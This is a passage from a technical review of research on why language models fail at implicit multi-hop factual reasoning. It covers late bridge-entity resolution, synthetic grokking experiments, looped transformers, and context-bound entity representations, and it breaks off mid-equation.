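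A rescue also doesn't show that the lower layers held a missing fact. In a model with $L$ layers, a vector moved from layer $\ell_s$ down to layer $\ell_t$ goes through

$$L + (\ell_s - \ell_t)$$

layers in total. Moving it from layer 15 to layer 8 of 32 therefore gives it 39 layers of processing. The model may simply have needed more computation, as Jan and colleagues also suggest. Repeating only upper layers would help to separate the two explanations, because it adds depth without giving access to facts stored lower down.

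The layers at which back-patching works provide some evidence. In Llama 2 13B, successful back-patches at the last token mostly moved upper-layer vectors to low layers, as the late-resolution hypothesis predicts. At the token "Imagine", however, the most useful vectors came from low layers. Biran and colleagues interpret this as giving the model a better chance at the first hop, which is different from giving a bridge entity that was resolved late another chance to be used in the second.

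### Is the bridge entity later in failures?

The hypothesis also predicts a difference in timing before any intervention. The table shows the average layer at which Patchscopes first finds the bridge entity at the end of the first hop, along with the share of failures that back-patching at the same position rescues:

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge appears in successes | Bridge appears in failures | Failures rescued |
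|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

On average, the bridge entity appears in later layers for failed queries than for successful ones in only four of the six models, and in Llama 2 7B the difference is just 0.2 layers. These averages leave out every query in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity, which is 22 to 59% of failures.

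Llama 3 8B fits the hypothesis best. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of layers that can each retrieve a fact, and these sets end at layer 14 on average. A bridge entity that appears at layer 12 would therefore leave few layers for a second lookup.

Pythia 6.9B hardly fits the late-resolution explanation. In its failures, the bridge entity appears before layer 5 on average, slightly earlier than in its successes, with most of the layers still to come. Yet back-patching rescues more failures in this model than in any other, so it is probably repairing something other than late resolution there.

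In 33 to 65% of failures, depending on the model, Patchscopes also found the right final answer at the last token. The second hop may have worked in these cases and the failure come afterward, or Patchscopes may have completed the hop itself. It inserts each vector into every layer of the second prompt, including low ones, so the vector gets extra processing, much as it does in back-patching. If the vector encodes "Lennon's spouse", the second pass may work out "Yoko Ono" even though the first never did. For the same reason, the layers in the table may be earlier than those at which the original pass could use the bridge entity.

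### Entities that arrive as pictures

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied late resolution by comparing 14 vision-language models with their text-only counterparts. Both were asked the same questions, such as which country a glacier is in, but the vision-language models were given a picture of the glacier and the text-only models were given its name. Even after excluding questions where the vision-language model misidentified the picture, 11 of the 14 did worse than their counterparts. The worst affected, a model from the LLaVA family, scored 23%, compared with 41% for its text-only counterpart.

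They then trained probes to identify pictured objects from the internal states of five models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy with pictures, the probes succeeded from the first layers. In three LLaVA models, which lost a lot of accuracy, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. This pattern matches the hypothesis, but the LLaVA models also had much less training on images, which could cause both the late identification and the lost accuracy.

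Venhoff and colleagues patched the LLaVA models with the early MLP outputs that the text model produces for an entity's name. This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The result shows that the LLaVA models lack the early lookup. But the patched outputs may already contain the answer, so the recovery does not show that answers were lost because facts were resolved too late.

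Back-patching tests more directly whether facts are resolved too late, because it moves the model's own late-layer vectors to earlier layers. With the layers fixed in advance, it recovered only 13%, slightly less than the random placement. The entity's vector may have been in a form that the early layers could not use.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

In January 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the final answer to a multi-hop question sometimes appears in earlier layers than the intermediate answer. This should not happen if a model must find the intermediate answer first, such as identifying Lennon before it can find Ono. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using queries with two to four hops. The main analysis covers queries for which the model answers both the full question and every single-fact question correctly.

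For four-hop queries in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the end of the subject's name at layer 5.6 on average. Among queries where Patchscopes found both, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in 37% of two-hop queries, 46% of three-hop queries and 70% of four-hop queries.

For two-hop queries, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, which agrees with the order that Biran and colleagues found. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average for every number of hops.

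Chance could account for some of the inversions. An entity's first appearance is the earliest match among many noisy outputs, so common names tend to appear early. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes often produces country and city names from low layers regardless of the query. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the query, the inversion in four-hop queries remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter.

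They explain the inversions by treating the model's prediction as a mixture of routes:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $e_n$ is the final answer and $\pi$ is a route to it. One route goes through each bridge entity in turn. On a more direct route, the words of the query together trigger recall of the answer at the last token, before the model has resolved every bridge entity. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the answer from what the model has recalled. In this account, a model fails because the two-hop query triggers too little recall of the knowledge needed for the second hop, or because attention does not extract the answer strongly enough. Back-patching helps by strengthening recall in the low layers.

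The direct route is hard to distinguish from a shortcut. Texts about "Imagine" presumably often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could associate the song and the word "spouse" with her without identifying Lennon. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts use this early signal directly. Selecting queries for which the model knows each individual fact does not rule out a shortcut, because the model can know the facts and still answer without using them.

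They also tested whether the early signal affects the answer. In an otherwise normal run, they replaced individual vectors with vectors from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer vectors at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker than at the subject. The early signal therefore seems to matter much more in GPT-J, where the average order relative to the first bridge entity is normal, than in Llama 3 8B, where the reversal is clearest. The inversions are evidence against the idea that every answer must wait for the bridge entity, but they don't show that late resolution is harmless when a model does go step by step.

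But shortcuts cannot explain all successful two-hop answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) argues that the filter in *Hopping Too Late* misses associations between the subject and the answer. That criticism is a little harsh, since the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is" should catch the strongest associations, but weaker ones may appear only with the full question. The paper's own dataset, SOCRATES, includes only queries whose subject and answer never occur together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents.

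When the bridge entity was a country, the best models answered over 80% of the SOCRATES queries for which they knew both facts, but when it was a year, they answered only about 6%. Patchscopes also detected bridge countries more often than bridge years in Mistral 7B. Many failures with years may therefore happen because the bridge entity never forms clearly, not because it forms too late.

### Failures at other steps

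The bridge entity can also score higher than the right answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied 568 queries such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" in Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores of the right answer (Leopold), the bridge entity (Maria) and Mozart's own spouse (Constanze). The right answer ranked first in 52.3% of queries and the bridge entity in 42.4%.

Yu and colleagues traced these failures to what the last token reads from "mother". The vector at "mother" is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", so in the upper layers it already favors "Maria" as the next word. In the failures, the last token reads this vector at about layer 28. Weights in the remaining layers that lead from Maria to Leopold do raise Leopold's score, but Maria's score rises more. Yu and colleagues say that this partly agrees with the late-resolution hypothesis. The important difference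 is that the upper layers still have access to the second fact. The effect may depend on word order, because "mother" comes before "spouse" here, while "Imagine" comes after both relations in the Lennon query.

One remedy is to train a link that lets layer 6, on a second pass, read from higher layers of the first pass. With this link, accuracy on two-hop queries rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B. Like back-patching, the method also adds computation, which may account for part of the gain, and the training itself may have helped.

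*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that on math problems, skipping layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens. If the same is true of two-hop queries, a vector for Lennon that forms at "Imagine" in the upper half comes too late to help at "is".

Csordás and colleagues also compared queries with different numbers of hops. If a model resolved one hop after another, queries with more hops should rely on higher layers. They found no such shift, although they used only 20 examples for each number of hops. This result fits better with the mixture of routes that Liu and colleagues propose than with a strict sequence of lookups.

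Finally, the bridge entity may appear in time but in the wrong form. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) notes that standard synthetic experiments do not force a model to represent an entity the same way when it is the output of one fact as when it is the input to another. If the vector for "the performer of Imagine" differs too much from the one for "John Lennon", it will not match the stored key, however many layers remain. This could explain failures like those in Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge entity appears early. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes a model that retrieves the bridge entity correctly but often does not use it in the higher layers. The cause may be training rather than too few remaining layers.

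## Do the upper layers need practice at combining facts?

A model can identify the bridge entity in time and still fail to use it. When a model learns that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, the text usually gives Lennon's name, so the lower layers can look up the fact and the upper layers don't have to learn it too. If Lennon then appears only as an internal vector halfway up the network, the layers above may never have learned to retrieve the fact from it. On this view, two-hop queries fail because training didn't teach the upper layers the facts they need, not because the model resolves the first hop too late.

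Researchers have tested this mainly by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic facts, so that they know every combination in the training data.

### Combining facts long after memorizing them

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) designed the experiment that most later work copies. They generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. They trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop queries with their answers. The queries combined only 95% of the facts (practiced facts), so the model had no practice at combining the other 5% (isolated facts).

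The model fit its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new queries about practiced facts had never exceeded 9.2%. But when training continued for about 50 times as long, it became almost perfect. Researchers call such a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking". On queries that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

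Wang and colleagues explain both results by how much the model has to store. Memorizing everything takes 313,600 entries, one for each single fact and each two-hop answer. Combining facts takes at most 80,000, because the lower layers store all 40,000 facts and the upper layers store a second copy of only those facts that training queries use as a second hop. Training penalizes large weights, so the model slowly moves to the solution that stores less. More queries per fact should make it move sooner, and they did. With 18 queries per practiced fact, the model reached 96.7% on new queries before it had finished memorizing the training queries. A larger dataset with the same ratio did not make the model move sooner.

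The more efficient solution does not store isolated facts in the upper layers, because no training query needs them there. A second task supports this explanation. When the model had to compare two entities, such as which of two people is younger, it succeeded with isolated facts as well. It could look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so the upper layers only had to compare them. The model can therefore use isolated facts, but not when it has to look them up in the upper layers.

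### The second fact decides

If the missing copy is the problem, a query should fail only when its second fact is isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* by including queries that combine practiced and isolated facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, repeats the test with an 8-layer model and examines the model's layers.

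The model eventually answered correctly almost all new queries that combined two practiced facts, and over 80% of those that combined an isolated fact followed by a practiced one. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near zero, whatever the first fact was.

Ye and colleagues also show that practice with a fact as the first hop of a query doesn't prepare the model to use it as the second. When they removed some facts from the second position in every training query but left them in the first, the model could still use these facts as first hops but failed on queries that needed them as second hops. Facts that appeared more often as second hops during training became usable there earlier.

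Late resolution can't explain this pattern. When the first fact is practiced, the bridge entity should form equally early whether the second fact is practiced or isolated. Yet accuracy is almost 100% with a practiced second fact and almost zero with an isolated one.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

In the 8-layer model, the bridge entity forms by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Above that layer, the final answer starts to emerge at the position of the second relation. Early in training, replacing the bridge vector with one for the same entity from a different fact usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly when the replacement came from a practiced fact, and later still when it came from an isolated one. Accuracy on the matching types of query rose at the same times. Isolated facts eventually work as first hops because they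 produce a bridge vector that the upper layers can already use.

To find out what the upper layers do with single facts, the researchers tried to predict the last layer's vector from the layer-5 vector with one matrix:

$$h^{8} \approx W h^{5}$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the last relation in the prompt. The fit was almost perfect for single facts, even on examples not used to find $W$, but much worse for two-hop queries. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the vector would already encode Yoko Ono by layer 5, and layers 6 to 8 only have to convert it into an output. In the two-hop version, those layers still have to combine Lennon with "spouse".

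The upper layers might still use Lennon's position despite the good linear fit, so the researchers also blocked attention to it. Doing this in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts, but blocking the path from the bridge entity in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

The researchers conclude that training on single facts teaches the upper layers to map but not to reason. This is close to Wang and colleagues' missing copy, because in both accounts the upper layers have no entry that leads from an internal vector for Lennon to Yoko Ono.

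### Giving the upper layers practice

One repair was to supply this entry. The researchers collected layer-5 vectors for entities and relations, fed them into layer 6 in pairs, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answers to isolated facts. They added no two-hop queries about these facts. After 7,750 steps of this training (the original training took 3.5 million), the model did much better on queries with isolated second facts.

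This is the best evidence against a pure timing explanation, at least in this model. The bridge entity still forms at layer 5, and the three layers above it are enough. Back-patching doesn't contradict this, because moving a bridge vector down also brings it to layers that already hold the second fact. But the repair teaches the upper layers each isolated fact again rather than giving them a general ability to use facts stored in lower layers.

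Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training text. In a two-hop query such as "Imagine, performer, spouse", the bridge vector, here representing Lennon, forms at the second position. They therefore added copies of all single facts with a meaningless placeholder in front, such as "placeholder, Lennon, spouse", so that Lennon appears at the second position there too. A standard 8-layer model then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly on a small dataset with 200 entities and 20 relations.

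Adding placeholders only to the isolated facts didn't work. The practiced facts needed them too, and the model still needed two-hop queries about practiced facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the two groups, so that learning to combine practiced facts helps the model combine isolated ones. They didn't look inside the model, and it isn't obvious why the method works, because the prompt still contains Lennon's name and the lower layers could use it to look up his spouse. On the full-size dataset, accuracy on isolated facts improved much more slowly and did not reach 100% in the time available. Still, the result shows that a standard transformer can learn to combine isolated facts without any change to its architecture.

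### Lennon as an output and Lennon as an input

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* tests whether the vector from which a model predicts "John Lennon" can stand in for his name. The model is a GPT-2 that has learned the equivalents of "Imagine, performer, Lennon" and "Lennon, spouse, Ono". The researchers inserted the vector where the second fact has Lennon's name. If the model treated the vector and the name as the same, it would still give the right answer. It failed completely on combinations it hadn't trained on.

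Identity sentences for the bridge entities, the equivalent of "Lennon, Lennon", were then added to the training data. The model began to answer two-hop queries, although it had seen none in training. When only some bridge entities had correct identity sentences, accuracy was close to the proportion of bridge entities that had them.

Their explanation uses the same bias toward a small nuclear norm as the identity-bridge theory of the reversal curse. A direct link from "Imagine" to "Ono" lowers the norm only when the training data includes identity sentences, so the model learns the link only in that case.

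This isn't two-step reasoning, as the researchers point out, since their one-layer model learns the same trick and can't do two lookups in sequence. The method also gets worse as the task becomes more varied. Models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma were almost perfect with one first-hop relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number rose to nine. When Venuto and Venuto tried an adapted version with 20 relations in both positions and no two-hop training queries, accuracy was zero. Identity sentences can make the two versions of Lennon more alike, but they don't teach the upper layers to look up his spouse.

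### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, runs the same layers several times in one forward pass and feeds the output of each round into the next. A fact stored in those layers is available in every round, so the model doesn't need a second copy of it.

This was the other repair in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. The researchers made the top half of the network share its weights with the bottom half. They also trained looped models on facts about people from Wikidata, written as natural-language text. These are the results for GPT-style models, in percent:

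| First fact | Second fact | Standard, invented facts | Looped, invented facts | Looped, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | about 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practiced | over 80 | 97 | 98 |
| Practiced | Isolated | near 0 | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0 | 84 | 66 |

An appendix gives a lower figure, about 60%, for a looped model on queries with two isolated facts, and shows that deeper looped models do better. Looping also raised the cosine similarity between the bridge vector at layer 5 and the vector that the entity's own name produces at layer 1, from about zero to 0.81.

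*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) found that a four-layer block run twice learned to combine isolated facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model with the same amount of computation never did. The gain therefore doesn't come from added depth alone. The looped model learned slowly, needing about 7,000 passes through the data, or 2,000 if the block ran four times.

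Looping can still fail when the isolated facts are more separate from the practiced ones. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two groups of 500 entities with no facts linking them, and trained two-hop queries only on the first group. The looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new queries about the first group but only 8.3% of those about the second, even though it gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first round in both groups and could recall every individual fact within one round.

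What differed was the format. The bridge vector's cosine similarity to the embedding of the entity's name, which is the vector that the first layer normally receives, was only about 0.3. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed the two between rounds, without any further training:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\hat{e}_b$$

Here $h$ is the bridge vector and $\hat{e}_b$ is the normalized embedding of the entity to which the model assigns the highest probability. Accuracy on the second group rose to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and accuracy on both groups approached 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5. The change works a bit like a chain of thought inside a single pass, since the model selects a word and that word is fed back in.

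Fu and colleagues built this step into a new architecture, DiscoLoop, which reached about 95% on the second group when the facts were in simple English. A version with 440 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. These benchmarks cover general language and science questions and don't test how well a model combines stored facts.

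In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new single facts to shared-layer models that had already learned to combine facts. The models could use a new fact as a first hop immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but not the answer, unless they were trained for another long period or on many more examples of combinations. Shared weights make a new fact available in every round, but evidently don't ensure that the model can use it there.

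### Longer chains

Even with practiced facts, longer chains of facts can take far more practice. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", with 500 people and 20 relations. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the models answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, accuracy was at most 2.5%. The models needed 200,000 questions to learn three hops and two million to learn four.

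The number of possible relation sequences grows similarly, from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. To test whether this was the cause, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question. The models then needed only the original 20,000 questions. Starting with short chains and gradually adding longer ones also reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with the number of hops. The tests cover only a few dataset sizes and chain lengths, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

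Looped models may need less of this training. Kohli and colleagues trained one on progressively longer chains in a much smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations. It took over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19. Some looped models could also answer longer chains than they had trained on if they ran more rounds at test time, though too many rounds made the answers worse. One that had learned chains of up to 16 hops could answer chains of 24.

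### From symbols to biographies

Most of these models learned strings of symbols. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used biographies of 100,000 invented people, which are closer to ordinary language. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The training data included five differently worded versions of each biography.

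A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on questions correctly answered about 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all had this problem.

Karmim and colleagues then added combinations about some of the people to the pretraining data. They later fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of these people and tested it on the rest. When the added text left the friend unnamed, the model answered 54 to 76% of two-hop questions correctly, depending on the format. When the text always named the friend, accuracy was 2%, no better than without the added text. For people who appeared in no combination, accuracy was 1 to 2% in every format. A Llama-style model gave similar results.

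The 54 to 76% may overstate how well the model combines facts. The people in the test had already appeared in combinations during pretraining, so the model may have memorized some answers as single associations. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1%, which is consistent with this. Because friends and enemies always came from the same group, the experiment can't show whether the first or the second fact caused the failures.

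### Models trained on ordinary text

The small models show that a lack of practice is enough to make two-hop queries fail, but not how often it causes failures in large language models. Their scores of zero clearly don't generalize to large ones, since even on the SOCRATES queries, the best models usually succeeded when the bridge entity was a country.

In ordinary text, few facts are probably either fully practiced or fully isolated. A phrase like "the wife of the man who wrote Imagine" gives a model practice at looking up Lennon's spouse without his name. Facts about countries probably get more of this practice than facts about years, which could partly explain why models did so badly on SOCRATES queries whose bridge entity was a year. Ordinary text also repeats names constantly, so models see something like identity sentences without anyone adding them to the training data.

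Related facts also often occur together. An article about "Imagine" may mention both Lennon and Ono, but it's hard to predict what a model learns from that. It may link the song directly to Ono, which helps with this one question but not with others about Lennon. If the article always names Lennon, it may also fail to provide practice at combining the facts. The biography results suggest this, since adding text that named the friend didn't help. But Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, in which many related facts occur together, could have the same effect as the combinations they added.

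How much practice real text provides is equally uncertain. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a standard model needs about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact before it learns to combine even practiced facts, while a public set of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia has only about 0.5 per fact. To get enough examples for their test, the researchers had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people. However, a set of test questions is weak evidence of how often combinations occur in trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

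Large models seem to store extra copies of many facts, as Hochman and colleagues found, but it isn't known whether these copies result from practice. Researchers could test this directly by counting how often each fact appears without its subject's name in a model's public training data. If practice matters as much as it does in the small models, that count should predict which facts the model can use as a second hop, even among facts it recalls equally well on their own.

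## Why does a fact stay tied to the wording and role in which it was learned?

A model may have several context-bound representations of the same person, which are vectors that depend on the context. For example, the vector from which it predicts John Lennon's name can differ from the vector it computes when it reads his name, and a fact attached to one may not be retrievable from the other.

Suppose $h(e,c)$ is the vector that the model computes for entity $e$ in context $c$. Training on a fact about $e$ in that context teaches the later layers a readout $g$, so that $g(h(e,c))$ gives the right answer. The representation is context-bound for this fact if $g(h(e,c'))$ fails in some other context $c'$ that identifies the same entity. The two vectors can differ without the representation being context-bound, as long as the readout still works. For example, the vector at "Lennon" always varies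 a little with the words before it.

"Context" can mean three things here:

- **The surrounding text.** The model can name a person's employer after the sentences that preceded it in training, but not after the person's name alone.
- **The entity's role.** The model represents a person differently when it reads the name as the subject of a sentence and when it predicts the name as the object.
- **The task format.** The model can recite a fact as a statement but can't use it to answer a question or carry out an instruction.

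### Biographies told once and told five ways

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people to study the effect of the surrounding text. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues with five sentences that call her "she". Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and asked it the same questions about the other half.

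With one biography per person and the sentences always in the same order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of an attribute correctly over 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which come straight after the name, but scored only 33% on them. A model over five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

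What helped was variety in the training text:

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in random orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to find where the model holds each attribute. They read the last layer's vector at six points in a biography, each just before one of the attributes. When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the attributes in a fixed order, the employer probe's accuracy was about 2% until the word directly before the employer's name, where it rose to almost 100%. When the model was trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first point, where the model had read the person's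 name but none of the attributes.

Another probe was given only the person's name, without the biography. Across the training sets, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions. This is stronger evidence than most probes give, because the probe finds the attribute at the name in the same models that can answer questions about it.

### Why variety moves a fact to the name

Next-token training rewards any clue that predicts the next word. If $v$ is Anya's employer and $a_1, \dots, a_4$ are the attributes before it, training on the fixed-order biography lowers

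$$-\log p(v \mid \text{name}, a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$$

whereas a question about her employer depends on $p(v \mid \text{name})$. The model can do well on the first without learning the second, because the other attributes identify Anya too. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. The chance that anyone else shares both with Anya is under 1%. An entry that leads from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" to "Meta Platforms" therefore serves training as well as one that leads from her name, but it is useless for a question that gives only the name.

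Reordering makes these other clues unreliable. In a random order, the employer comes first in one biography out of six, where the name is the only clue. In the others it follows varying attributes, so only the name precedes it in every version, and a single association from name to employer covers them all. Giving each person one random order doesn't have this effect, since each employer still follows just one set of clues. Rewording has a similar effect to reordering, because the model can no longer rely on a particular sentence as a cue for the university. Repeating the full name in every sentence, with the order and wording unchanged, also raised the probe's accuracy for the employer, measured one attribute early, from 2% to 56%.

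This can't be the whole explanation. With five random orders, the chance that a given attribute comes first at least once is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 60\%$$

and yet the model answered 96.6% of the questions. It evidently attaches attributes to names even in many cases where the text never forced it to.

Allen-Zhu and Li took a training set with one biography per person and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed and the fine-tuning questions were only about celebrities. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. So a fact doesn't have to appear in several wordings if the training data includes enough similar facts that do.

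Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a mechanism that could produce this transfer. In their one-layer transformer, the vector for a subject contains a sum of all its attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that matches the relation. The MLP also worked on entirely new facts without further training when they froze it and gave it suitable subject vectors. An MLP that had learned to select attributes from celebrities' names could therefore do so for anyone whose name vector contains their attributes. Nobody has shown that the biography models work this way, and this mechanism differs from the standard account, in which the MLPs themselves store the facts.

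### Facts that work in only one kind of question

In part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could already answer simple questions about the biographies and asked them for the same facts in other forms. A model that gives Anya's full birth date correctly may fail when asked for the year alone. The training text always put the month and day before the year, so the model seems to have learned the year as a continuation of "October 2" rather than as a fact about Anya. Golovneva and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that could give people's full names but not their last names alone.

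They also fine-tuned models to say whether a person was born in an even month. The models could recall birth months almost perfectly, and there are only twelve months to classify. But after training on 10,000 people, the models were right about new people only 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the models wrote down the month first, they were right 94% of the time. When asked which of two people had the "luckier" major under an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors, the models scored 54% after training on 50,000 people. With the majors written out, they scored 99.6%.

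Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't efficiently manipulate stored knowledge without a chain of thought. But these tasks need two steps, from the person to the month and from the month to "even", so models may fail at them for the same reason they fail at two-hop queries. The birth year result is better evidence that facts are tied to the format, since recalling the year requires no second fact.

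Practice with a format can carry over to facts that never appeared in it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) similarly reports that models were much better at retrieving new capitals learned only as statements if they had earlier practiced answering requests. This held whether the earlier requests were about currencies or about unrelated capitals with wrong answers. The models must therefore be transferring a way of getting from a request to a stored fact.

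Rewording the training text did not enable the models to answer reversed questions, which give a person's attributes and ask for the name. Given all six attributes, such as birth date and birth city, the models almost never produced even the first name. This was true even after training on five shuffled biographies per person with the full name in every sentence. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some attributes before the name. Varied wording can therefore help a model recall a fact without the original surrounding text, but still only when the question supplies the person's name.

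### One entity, two representations

Wang and Sun, in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute this to the way transformers represent entities. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a brain or network combines separate pieces of information into one concept. Like Grosse and colleagues, Wang and Sun point to the split between the lower layers, which recognize names, and the upper layers, which prepare to produce them. From "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", a model forms a concept of Mary in its upper layers, but a later text that starts with her name activates a separate concept in the lower layers, a problem they call inconsistency.

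Wang and Sun tested whether transformers can learn reversal at all, using a model that gave each entity a single vector and predicted the entity directly instead of spelling out its name. The training data contained every fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for a separate group. They then tested the model on that second group's missing direction.

Standard GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 18 layers learned to reverse the facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The weakest results came from the smaller datasets, but even the smallest had 2,500 entities in the group with both directions, far more than the 140 pairs from which a 24-layer transformer failed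 to learn reversal in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

The researchers then gave each entity a name of two tokens, such as a first and a last name, and trained ordinary next-token models on the same facts. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0% at every depth they tried, whether or not the model used the same vectors for reading and producing tokens.

Their remedy follows a design called JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Lower "recognition" layers turn a name into a concept vector. The "semantic" layers above take the vectors for Tom and "wife" and predict the concept vector that the recognition layers produce for Mary. Training pulls the prediction toward Mary's vector and away from those of other entities in the same batch. Mary therefore has the same representation as a subject and as an object by design. These are the mean reciprocal ranks on reversed facts:

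| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The jump from complete failure to 0.86 is good evidence that inconsistency matters. It isn't conclusive, because the design also replaces next-token prediction with a different objective, and changing the objective is known to help with reversal.

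### Learning about one person disturbs another

The scores in the table fall as the models get deeper. Wang and Sun attribute this to what they call entanglement. Training can change a model's concept of Mary Stone only by changing the weights that produce it, and other names use the same weights.

Suppose the last recognition layer builds the concepts $a$ and $b$ from shared columns $v_i$, with activations $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$:

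$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

If the activations stay fixed, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$ changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

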